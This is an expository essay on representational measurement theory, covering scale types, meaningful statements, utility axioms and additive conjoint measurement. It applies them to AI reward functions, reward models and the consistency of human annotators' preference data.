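# When a Formula for Value Is Meaningful: Measurement Theory and AI Objectives

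## Measurement scales and the test of meaningfulness

Representational measurement theory is a branch of mathematics and the philosophy of science. It studies when numbers can represent things, and which conclusions drawn from the numbers are also true of the things. Physicists, psychologists and mathematicians developed it for quantities such as length, temperature and loudness. It applies equally well to value quantities, which are numbers that represent how good an outcome, an action or a response is. The objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the number that its training is meant to increase, and designers often compute it by adding, averaging or multiplying many value quantities.

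Suppose two judges score two options, A and B, and the option with the higher average wins. The first judge puts A three points above B, and the second puts B two points above A, so A wins. If the second judge had held the same opinion but scored out of 100 instead of 10, each of that judge's scores would have been ten times as large, and B would have won. Whether A's win reflects anything about the options depends on whether a point from one judge is worth the same as a point from the other, and we can't tell that from the scores alone.

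### From rods to numbers

Only some of the relations among numbers match anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives a standard example. Although 60 is twice 30, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as an object at 30, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. Measurement theorists therefore start with a set of objects and relations among them that an observer can check. They then look for a rule, called a scale, that assigns numbers to the objects so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the objects.

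Length is the easiest case. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe two things an observer can do with straight rods. One is to lay two rods side by side, line them up at one end and see which sticks out at the other. The second is to lay rods end to end, which makes a longer rod. Write a ≿ b for "a is at least as long as b", and a ∘ b for the rod that results from joining a and b. A scale of length is then a function f that gives every rod a positive number and meets two conditions:

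- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Whether such a function exists depends on how the rods behave. The side-by-side comparison must give a consistent order, so if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a must be at least as long as c. Joining a to b must give the same length as joining b to a, and with three rods it must not matter which two are joined first. Attaching the same extra rod to both a and b must not change which is longer. A rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone. Enough copies of a short rod, joined together, must be longer than any given long rod, which is called the Archimedean condition. And if a is longer than b, there must be a rod short enough that b with it attached is still shorter than a. A representation theorem is a proof that conditions like these are enough for f to exist. Most of them can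 be tested with actual rods, though Luce and Suppes note that nobody can test the Archimedean condition directly.

A uniqueness theorem concerns how much freedom is left in choosing f. If three copies of rod a, laid end to end, exactly match five copies of rod u, then every acceptable f must satisfy 3f(a) = 5f(u), so f(a) is five-thirds of f(u). When the match is inexact, using more copies gives a closer estimate of the ratio. Counting copies this way fixes the ratio of f for every rod to f(u), so the only free choice is the number assigned to u. If u is one metre long, setting f(u) = 1 gives lengths in metres, and setting f(u) = 100 gives the same lengths in centimetres.

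Other changes to the numbers break the match between adding lengths and joining rods. If we add 10 to every number, rods of length 2 and 3 become 12 and 13, which sum to 25, but the rod made by joining them goes from 5 to 15. Squaring also fails, because 4 and 9 do not add up to 25, but it does keep the rods in the same order. Someone who could only compare rods side by side, and not join them, would have no reason to prefer lengths to squared lengths. How freely we can change a scale's numbers therefore depends on which relations they have to preserve.

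Sensations and preferences have no obvious counterpart to joining rods, and the modern theory grew out of a dispute over whether they can be measured without one. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members were still divided when they issued their final report in 1940. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement required an operation like joining rods, and that psychology had none. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and classified scales by the numerical transformations each permits. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, organised the subject around the two questions of existence and uniqueness. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in *Foundations of Measurement*, began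 a three-volume treatise of representation and uniqueness theorems, many of them for cases with no operation like joining. Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers, but these later theorists agreed with Campbell that the rule should rest on relations that someone can check.

### Five types of scale

An admissible transformation replaces the numbers with others that represent the quantity just as correctly, as converting metres to feet does for length. The set of admissible transformations defines a scale's type. Five types matter for value quantities.

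| Scale | Admissible transformations of x | Physical example | Value example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | an annotator's rating of a response |
| Interval | ax + b, with a greater than 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | utility in expected-utility theory |
| Ratio | ax, with a greater than 0 | length | strength of an option in paired choices |
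| Difference | x + b | logarithm of length | logarithm of that strength |
| Absolute | none except leaving x alone | number of people in a room | share of annotators who prefer A to B |

Stevens also listed nominal scales, such as the numbers on football players' shirts, which are only labels.

Mineral hardness numbers show only an order, which comes from seeing which mineral scratches which. Ratings often show only an order too. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that an annotator with a three-point scale may see the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3. If only the order counts, 1, 2 and 50 would record the annotator's judgments as faithfully as 1, 2 and 3.

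Utility is a number that represents preferences. In expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s, the preferences are among gambles. A gamble that yields g with probability p, and h otherwise, has utility pU(g) + (1 − p)U(h). Replacing U everywhere with aU + b, where a is positive, changes the utility of every gamble to a times its old value plus b. The ranking of gambles stays the same, so the unit and zero point of utility are both arbitrary.

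The ratio-scale example comes from a model of choice that Suppes and Zinnes call the Bradley-Terry-Luce system. Each option has a positive strength v, and the probability that a person picks a over b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)). If a and b have strengths of 3 and 1, this probability is 75%, and it is the same if they have strengths of 30 and 10.

The same model gives a difference scale for the logarithms of the strengths. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between two items' logarithms, so it stays the same when all strengths are multiplied by a constant, which adds a constant to every logarithm. The unit is fixed, because doubling the logarithms changes the predictions. Strengths of 3 and 1 would become 9 and 1, and the predicted probability would rise from 75% to 90%. The logarithm of length also has a difference scale, since changing from metres to centimetres adds 2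 to every base-10 logarithm.

Counts are on an absolute scale because there is no unit or zero point to choose. Probabilities are also on an absolute scale, but the reason is less obvious. If the only requirement were that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, probability would be on a ratio scale, like length, and an event could have a "probability" of 50.1. Luce and Suppes rule this out using independence. An event that is certain counts as independent of itself, so its probability must equal its own square, and the only positive number that does is 1.

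Suppes and Zinnes stress that you cannot determine a scale's type from the numbers alone. The figures 7, 4 and 2 might be hardnesses, temperatures or head counts, and you need to know what they represent, and how, to tell which changes are harmless. With several inputs, it also matters whether they share a scale. Inputs share a scale if any change of unit or zero must apply to all of them at once, and they are on separate scales if each may change on its own. For example, two readings from one thermometer share a scale, but scores from two judges who have never agreed on what a point is worth are on separate scales.

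### Which statements are meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of its scales. They illustrate the idea with a head count, which passes trivially, and four less obvious sentences, here slightly reworded:

- Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839.
- Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen on July 3, 1814.
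- Today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's.
- The change in maximum temperature from yesterday to today is 0.95 times the change from today to tomorrow.

The claim that Stendhal weighed 150 is meaningless without a unit, because if it is true in pounds, it is false in kilograms, where the figure is about 68. The comparison with Austen is meaningful because changing the unit multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Both weights must be in the same unit, however. If Stendhal's were in pounds and Austen's in kilograms, the ratio of his weight to hers would be about 2.2 times too large.

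The ratio of two temperatures fails the test. If the maximum temperatures on two days are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, their ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and their ratio is 1.15. The ratio of two temperature changes passes. If three maxima are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the changes are 19 and 20 degrees, and their ratio is 0.95. In Celsius each change is five-ninths as large, so the ratio is still 0.95. Subtracting one temperature from another removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing one change by the other removes the arbitrary unit.

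Naming a unit can make a meaningless statement meaningful. "Stendhal weighed 150 pounds" is meaningful because it compares Stendhal's weight with that of a standard object, and the ratio of the two weights is the same in any unit. Naming Fahrenheit also makes a claim about the ratio of two temperatures definitely true or false. But Suppes and Zinnes argue that such a claim states a peculiar sort of fact about the weather, since it holds only relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit is the right scale and Celsius the wrong one, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

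In the technical sense used here, a statement about weight or mass is meaningful if its truth or falsity does not depend on the unit. A false statement can therefore be meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts on the claim that he weighs twice as much as an elephant, which is false in pounds, grams and every other unit of weight. A meaningless statement can still be understood. Suppes, in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, considers the sentence "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶". A physicist who heard it would understand it well enough to notice that the unit was missing and ask which one the speaker had in mind.

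The verdict also belongs to a whole statement, never to an operation such as addition. Take the claim that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. With readings of 1, 2 and 2 it is true. Move the zero up by one degree, so that the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and it is false. Yet the claim that January's average maximum was higher than February's is meaningful, although an average involves adding, because a new zero shifts both averages by the same amount. The two judges' averages can go either way. If the judges share an interval scale, "A has the higher average" is meaningful. If their scales are separate, it is not, and the tenfold change of unit that handed victory to B was an admissible transformation. (Suppes and Zinnes themselves allowed that their definition may be a necessary condition of meaningfulness and not a sufficient one.)

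### How value quantities enter AI

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives a numerical reward at each one. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

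Engineers already treat some changes to a reward function as harmless. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and requires that the measure stay the same under common changes to the reward function, such as positive linear rescaling. In measurement theory's terms, this requirement amounts to an assumption about which transformations of reward are admissible.

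Nobody can write down a formula for the reward a chatbot's answer should get, so developers learn one from human judgments. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers collect human comparisons between responses, use the pooled judgments to fit a reward model that gives each response a numerical score, and train the language model to score well. The policy here is the language model, or more exactly the probabilities it assigns to possible responses. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) formulates the language model's training as a search for the policy that maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

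Both of the theory's questions apply to this procedure. The existence question is whether the comparisons have enough structure for a score to represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the standard procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. It also argues that some annotations reflect no preference. A reward model fitted to such data still outputs a number for every response, so the output is not evidence that the comparisons have the required structure.

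On uniqueness, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) observes that training a model only to rank responses to the same request does not require its scores to be consistent between requests. The model may give 1 to a response to one request and 100 to a response to another, and the two scores may not be comparable. In effect, each request can have its own scale.

Language models now do much of the judging too. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested whether models' scores for the same texts agreed across scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points after conversion to a common range. It treats the disagreements as a neglected source of variation, which more reasoning effort can reduce in open models. This is a worse problem than the one with the human judges, where the second judge's units changed but the opinion did not. A language model given a different scale may return a different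 opinion, and converting its scores afterwards cannot undo that.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses an admissible transformation to compare two hate speech scales, one built from human ratings and the other from language models' ratings. Before comparing how hard the items were on each scale, it shifted all the human figures by one constant so that the scales agreed on the first item. This removed an arbitrary difference in zero point without changing the gaps between items. Hate speech scores from the two scales put comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

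Work of this kind is scattered. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory and proposes a general theory of measurement for the field. It would combine the representational approach with measure theory, the mathematics that underlies probability, and with the practical sciences of physical and psychological measurement. Perrier classifies some AI measurements by scale. A leaderboard rank is ordinal, a capability score from a statistical model of test answers could be interval, and training time and energy use are ratio quantities. The paper outlines a research programme and does not prove a representation theorem for any of these measurements. Perrier grants that a single scale of capability may not exist, since one system can beat another at some tasks and lose at others. The classification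 covers only measurements that people make of AI systems, and omits the rewards and reward-model scores that the systems are trained to increase.

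## Finding the scale type of a value quantity

We cannot tell the scale type of a value quantity from its numbers alone, so we have to look at the observations behind them. Someone may have ranked the outcomes, chosen among gambles, traded one attribute off against another, or combined goods and compared the results. Each kind of evidence supports a particular type of scale, but only if the judgments meet certain conditions.

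### Rankings

Suppose a person has only ranked some options, such as an assistant's possible answers to a question. Numbers can match the ranking if it meets two conditions. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. If a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the numbers would have to satisfy f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

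With finitely many options, we can represent any complete and transitive preference by giving each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Four options without ties then get 4, 3, 2 and 1. In practice, transitivity is hardest to satisfy for indifference. Someone may be indifferent between answers of 100 and 101 words, between 101 and 102, and so on up to 300, and still prefer 100 words to 300. For this reason, Suppes and Zinnes treat transitive indifference as an idealization.

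Any strictly increasing function of the numbers records the same ranking, so the scale is ordinal. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for decisions under uncertainty, which an agent faces constantly when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider a person who prefers x to y and y to z, and ask whether y is better than an even chance of x or z. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 for x, y and z fit the ranking and put the gamble's average, 5.5, below y. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 also fit the ranking, but put the same average above y.

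### Choices among gambles

The remedy is to observe preferences among the gambles themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions, or axioms, under which such preferences yield a utility. For any gambles L, M and N:

- **Completeness** and **transitivity:** both conditions on a ranking hold for gambles as well.
- **Continuity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
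- **Independence:** L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L and N is at least as good as the same mixture of M and N, provided that the chance of N is less than 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence with the example of a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. You get N if it landed heads, whatever you choose, and whichever of L or M you chose if it landed tails. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so it seems you should choose as if it had.

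The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and gives every gamble the expected utility of its outcomes. Any two such functions differ only in their unit and zero point, so utility has an interval scale.

The proof constructs the utility in steps that anyone can follow with a real person. Suppose the person ranks four outcomes for a parcel from best to worst: on time, late, damaged, lost. We set the utility of "on time" to 1 and of "lost" to 0. We then offer a choice between a parcel that will certainly be late and a gamble between on time and lost, and adjust the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 0.7 chance of on time, "late" gets a utility of 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the same procedure for "damaged" ends at a 0.4 chance, "damaged" gets a utility of 0.4.

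The endpoints were a free choice. With 100 for the best outcome and 20 for the worst, "late" gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and "damaged" gets 52. Some comparisons survive this change:

| Comparison | Endpoints 1 and 0 | Endpoints 100 and 20 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late is better than damaged | 0.7 > 0.4 | 76 > 52 | Yes |
| Late is better than an even chance of on time or lost | 0.7 > 0.5 | 76 > 60 | Yes |
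| Going from damaged to late gains as much as going from late to on time | 0.3 = 0.3 | 24 = 24 | Yes |
| Late is 1.75 times as good as damaged | 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 | 76 / 52 = 1.46 | No |

The equal gains in the third row mean that the person is observably indifferent between a late parcel and an even chance of one that is on time or damaged. But this indifference reflects how the person handles risk. Someone who hates uncertainty might accept a late parcel in place of a 0.9 chance of a punctual one, while still finding lateness just as much of a nuisance.

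Judgments that don't involve risk can also give an interval scale. A person can judge directly whether the difference between a and b is larger than the difference between c and d, and these judgments give an interval scale if they are orderly enough. Suppes and Zinnes describe a simple check for a person who has picked out midpoints among five ordered options, a to e. If the person judges b to be midway between a and c, c between b and d, and d between c and e, they should also judge c to be midway between a and e. Suppes and Zinnes complain that experimenters seldom test this. The same test would show whether the steps of a five-point rating scale are equal in an annotator's own judgment.

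Philosophers disagree about which method suits value. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* argues that comparisons of differences are the right model for intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. It considers the decision-based model plausible for some kinds of extrinsic value, such as usefulness as a means.

Real choices often violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, we can set the utility of nothing to 0. The first preference then means that U(1) > 0.89U(1) + 0.10U(5), so 0.11U(1) > 0.10U(5). The second means that 0.10U(5) > 0.11U(1), so no utility function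 can fit both. Some theorists think these people are making a mistake, while others think certainty can reasonably count for something extra. On either view, choices like these cannot put the person's values on an interval scale.

### Trade-offs between attributes

Many value quantities are totals of scores for separate attributes, such as an answer's accuracy and its clarity. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, showed that a person's preference ranking of combinations of two attributes can be enough to put both attributes on interval scales. This theory, called additive conjoint measurement, requires no gambles and no way of joining things together.

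The aim is to find scores f for accuracy and g for clarity such that the person prefers whichever answer has the higher total f + g. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and the ranking of accuracy levels must be the same at every level of clarity, and vice versa. Those conditions do not guarantee that scores exist, as a small example shows. Here a person has ranked nine answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

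| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low accuracy** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium accuracy** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **High accuracy** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so more accuracy is always better and so is more clarity. Now suppose that additive scores exist. Because rank 3 beats rank 2, and rank 8 beats rank 7:

- f(low) + g(medium) > f(medium) + g(low)
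- f(medium) + g(high) > f(high) + g(medium)

If we add the two lines, f(medium) and g(medium) cancel, leaving f(low) + g(high) > f(high) + g(low). But the person gave the inaccurate, clear answer rank 4 and the accurate, unclear one rank 5, so no additive scores can fit this ranking. The ranking violates double cancellation, which requires that whenever two preferences together imply a third in this way, the person also holds the third.

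Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, list a sufficient set of conditions, which includes a version of double cancellation for cases of indifference. Two others, solvability and the Archimedean condition, concern the range of options. Solvability requires that a change in one attribute can always be matched by a change in the other. This often fails at the extremes. For example, a listener cannot always make one tone as loud as another by adjusting its pitch, because human hearing has limits. Narens and Luce note that a weaker version is enough, which requires a match only when some levels overshoot it and others undershoot it. The Archimedean condition here uses equal steps in place of copies of a rod.

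The scale starts with a fixed step in clarity, from x to y, and a starting level of accuracy, a₀. The next level, a₁, is chosen so that a₁ with clarity x is exactly as good as a₀ with clarity y. Likewise, a₂ with x is as good as a₁ with y, and so on. Each rise in accuracy makes up for the same step in clarity, so the levels a₀, a₁ and a₂ are equally spaced and can be scored 0, 1 and 2. A smaller step in clarity gives a finer scale.

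We can still replace f with af + b and g with ag + c, where a is positive and the same for both. The two attributes therefore share a unit but have separate zeros. This makes it meaningful to say that going from low to medium accuracy is worth twice as much as going from medium to high clarity, but not that an answer scores higher on accuracy than on clarity, because someone could raise all the clarity scores by 10 without changing any preference. A small finite set of options usually leaves more freedom than this, since the scores can often change slightly without changing the order of any totals. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set determines the scores up to the choice of a shared unit and separate zeros.

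Preferences between combinations do not show that differences in total value measure how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) warns that decision analysts often overlook this. To measure strength of preference, their standard techniques need two further conditions, difference independence and difference consistency. Roughly, the first requires a given rise in accuracy to feel like an equally large gain at every level of clarity, and the second requires judgments of differences to agree with ordinary preferences. A designer who takes "worth twice as much" to describe strength of preference assumes that both conditions hold.

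### Joining goods together

To get a ratio scale for value the way we get one for length, we would need a way to combine goods so that the value of the whole equals the sum of the values of the parts. It would then be meaningful to call one thing twice as good as another. Goods would have to meet the same conditions as rods. For example, attaching the same extra rod to two others never changes which is longer. Likewise, if a is better than b, then a together with c must be better than b together with c.

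Everyday goods break this rule. Someone who owns no shoes may prefer a pen to a left shoe, but someone who already has the right shoe will prefer the left shoe to the pen. The obvious fix is to count a pair of shoes as one good, so that the interaction falls inside a single item. The philosopher G. E. Moore denied that any such fix works in general. His principle of organic unities, from 1903, is that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) illustrates the question with a person's life. The simplest view is that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days, but under Moore's principle, we must not assume this.

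Roderick Chisholm gave an example that conflicts with the condition on joining. Let a and c be two very similar beautiful paintings and b a beautiful piece of music, and suppose that contemplating a is slightly better than contemplating b. Contemplating b and c still seems better than contemplating a and c, because music and a painting offer more variety than two similar paintings. If values were additive, we would need both f(a) > f(b) and f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(c), which is impossible. One reply is that the music gains value when it accompanies a painting, so that b is better than a in that setting. But we could just as naturally suppose that c gains value from being seen alongside music, or that c loses value next to a similar painting, and neither assumption makes the example consistent with the condition.

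*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, partly by examining his method of judging things in isolation. But a defender of addition also needs a natural way of joining the things that have well-being. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel considers joining stretches of time within a life, whole lives lived side by side or one after another, and statements linked by "and". He finds that every candidate needs highly controversial assumptions about what is good. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* rejects the model of joined rods for value altogether. It reads additive formulas as claims about how one value depends on others, such as how the reasons for an action determine how choiceworthy it is. A designer can accept such a formula without believing that goods are measured by joining them. The parts then need scales from some other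 source, and those will often be interval scales.

Even for rods, using addition to represent joining is partly a convention. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if we replace each length x with eˣ, joining two rods corresponds to multiplying their numbers. The new numbers fit the observations equally well, but the admissible transformations become powers, so the scale is no longer a ratio scale. Scale type therefore depends both on how the rods behave and on which numerical operation we choose to represent joining.

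### When no real number will do

Values can have too little order to be represented by numbers, or too much. They have too little when two options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls particular things "incomparable" when no positive comparison between them is true, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. It calls abstract values, such as liberty and equality, "incommensurable" when they lack a common measure.

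A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from a tie. Suppose someone thinks that neither a career in music nor one in law would be better for them. If the two were equally good, a slightly better-paid law career would be better than the music career, but many people would still say that neither is better. A function f that assigns each career a real number cannot represent these judgments. Since neither of the original careers is better, f(law) must equal f(music), but then the better-paid law career would have a higher value than music.

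Preferences have too much order for real numbers to represent when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Suppose that someone would not accept any risk of death, however small, to gain a dollar. Let x be living with the extra dollar, y living without it, and z dying, and set f(x) = 1 and f(z) = 0. The person prefers x to y, so f(y) must be less than 1. A gamble that gives x with probability p and z otherwise has value p. The person prefers y to every such gamble with p below 1, so f(y) must also be at least 1. No real number meets both requirements. These preferences violate the continuity axiom. When goods can be combined, the same attitude violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that enough dollars, if each has positive value, add up to more than any finite value of a life.

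Defenders of continuity reply that people say such things but do not act accordingly. Most of us will cross a road to save a few dollars, even though crossing carries some risk of death. This is a good reason to doubt many claims that one good has absolute priority, though it does not show that every such claim is confused.

Real numbers can sometimes represent a ranking even when continuity fails. If L counts lives saved and M whole dollars saved, the score L + M/(M + 1) puts lives strictly first, because any number of dollars adds less than 1 (1,000 dollars add about 0.999) and each life adds 1. But these scores can't be meaningfully added, and averaging them over gambles would misstate the person's preferences. If both goods vary continuously, real numbers can't represent even the ranking. Each level of the higher good would need its own interval of scores, with no overlaps, so each interval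 would contain a fraction that no other interval does. But a continuum has more levels than there are fractions. Narens and Luce cite the general condition, due to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Real numbers can represent an order without ties only if we can list some of its members, possibly in an endless list, so that for any two distinct members the list includes one of them or a member between them.

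*Higher values and non-Archimedean additivity* (Carlson, 2007) shows how we can still measure values of this kind additively, using sets of ordered pairs of real numbers. The simplest way to use pairs is to compare lives first, and dollars only when lives are equal.

A designer who must represent value as a single real number might imitate strict priority with a large weight, say 1,000,000 for a life and 1 for a dollar. If no action can save more than $1,000, this weighting always puts a life ahead of money when outcomes are certain. It fails when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent maximizing the expected total would accept any chance of a death below 1 in 1,000 in order to save $1,000.

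### What a reward function takes for granted

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) applies these conditions to the rewards that train AI agents. It questions the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of every goal as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. It relies on a result from Michael Bowling and colleagues, who interpreted goals as preferences over outcomes and showed that a reward function of the usual kind can capture these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about how preferences extend over time.

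So a designer who writes down a reward function has accepted all five, whether or not they suit the goal. Abel and colleagues emphasize completeness most. They ask what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. If happiness and justice are incomparable, no reward function can encode both faithfully. They also cite Allais to argue that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive objectives. Expected utility does allow one common form of caution, in which each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, but it excludes rules such as penalizing a policy for the variance of its results.

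An agent that has to act can pick one of two incomparable options without treating it as at least as good as the other, so the need to act doesn't require a complete ranking. A numerical reward imposes one, and if it scores the two options equally, even a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. A designer may also decide that a good agent ought to satisfy an axiom such as independence even though people violate it, whereas for a psychologist those violations show that a utility function misdescribes people. Abel and colleagues do not propose abandoning reward. They want designers to know what the axioms exclude and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

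### Whether there is an order to measure

All these methods assume that the person would give much the same judgments if we asked again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare pieces of text, then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, which missed almost no swaps when their earlier reasoning was in view and more than half when it wasn't.

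*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for the same problem in two existing datasets. One, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. In 683 cases the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these, about 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The study examined 44 inconsistent scores for exactly identical exchanges and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14, depending on what came to mind.

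The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. It has no exact repeats, but the study found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

The study also tested whether inconsistency changes the labels that a model would learn from. The researchers measured how much each annotator's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, compared with prompts picked at random from those the person had rated, and split the annotators at the median of this measure. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if a majority rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the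 majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The headline figure of 18.6% probably overstates the effect. In the detailed results, using only the more consistent half instead of everyone flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, and 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two percentages. The 13-point gap is also between the two halves, so discarding one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. *PluriHarms* was also a demanding test, since its designers favoured prompts that people were likely to disagree about.

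The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. The dataset deliberately includes milder and more harmful versions of the same request, so a careful annotator should give varied ratings within a theme, while someone who condemns everything on certain topics will look consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. The repeated scores in PRISM are better evidence because the exchange was identical each time. The study leaves open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

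If a person's score for one reply can be anything from 10 to 100, the score doesn't even establish where the reply ranks, and no choice of scale type will fix that. But someone who picks A over B three times out of four may have a weak but real preference. To tell these cases apart, developers need to ask some questions twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* estimates that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Repetition would reveal which annotators answer at random, but not that two consistent annotators are measuring different quantities because one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other "emotionally supportive".

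## Testing a formula and choosing one that passes

Once we know the scale type of each input, we can test whether a conclusion drawn from a formula is meaningful. The test has five steps:

1. State the conclusion. It may be a ranking ("A scores higher than B"), a ratio ("A scores twice as high as B") or a threshold ("A scores at least 7"). One formula can pass for a ranking and fail for a threshold.
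2. List the inputs and the scale type of each.
3. Decide which inputs share a scale. Some cases fall in between, such as the conjoint scores for accuracy and clarity, which share a unit but have separate zeros.
4. Apply the admissible transformations, changing inputs on a shared scale together, and work out the conclusion again.
5. Look for a reversal, or prove that there is none. A single case in which the conclusion goes from true to false is enough to show that it is meaningless. A proof that it is meaningful has to cover every admissible transformation, which usually takes a line or two of algebra.

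### Two judges with separate scales

Narens and Luce work through an example with two judges and two options, a and b. The first judge scores a at 2 and b at 3. The second scores a at 3 and b at 1. We want to rank the options. Each judge uses a separate ratio scale, so we may multiply each judge's scores by any positive number. Suppose we multiply the first judge's scores by 10 and the second's by 2. The table shows the effect on each option's average and geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product.

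| | Option a | Option b | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 and 3 | 3 and 1 | |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | a |
| Geometric mean | 2.45 | 1.73 | a |
| Rescaled scores | 20 and 6 | 30 and 2 | |
| Average | 13 | 16 | b |
| Geometric mean | 10.95 | 7.75 | a |

The ranking by averages reverses, so it is meaningless. If we multiply the first judge's scores by k and the second's by m, then a's average minus b's is (2m − k)/2, so b ranks first whenever k is more than twice m. Whenever two judges disagree, a large enough multiplier for either one puts that judge's favourite first. If both prefer the same option, no multiplier can change the result, so the average gives a meaningful ranking only when the judges already agree.

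The geometric mean passes because the new multipliers change every option's geometric mean by the same factor, √(km), so the order can't change. The ratio of a's geometric mean to b's also stays at √2. But a threshold such as "a's geometric mean is above 5" fails, because it is false in the first scoring and true in the second. We could fix this by having the same judges score a reference option and using that option's geometric mean as the threshold.

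The same problem arises when people divide scores by a baseline to make them comparable. Suppose system A completes 10 translation tasks and 40 coding tasks an hour, and system B completes 20 of each. If we divide by A's results, B scores 2 and 0.5, for an average of 1.25, and A averages 1. If we divide by B's results, A scores 0.5 and 2, so A averages 1.25 and B averages 1, and each system wins when the other is the baseline. Dividing by a baseline only changes each task's unit, so the geometric mean ranks the systems the same way with either baseline, and in this example they tie.

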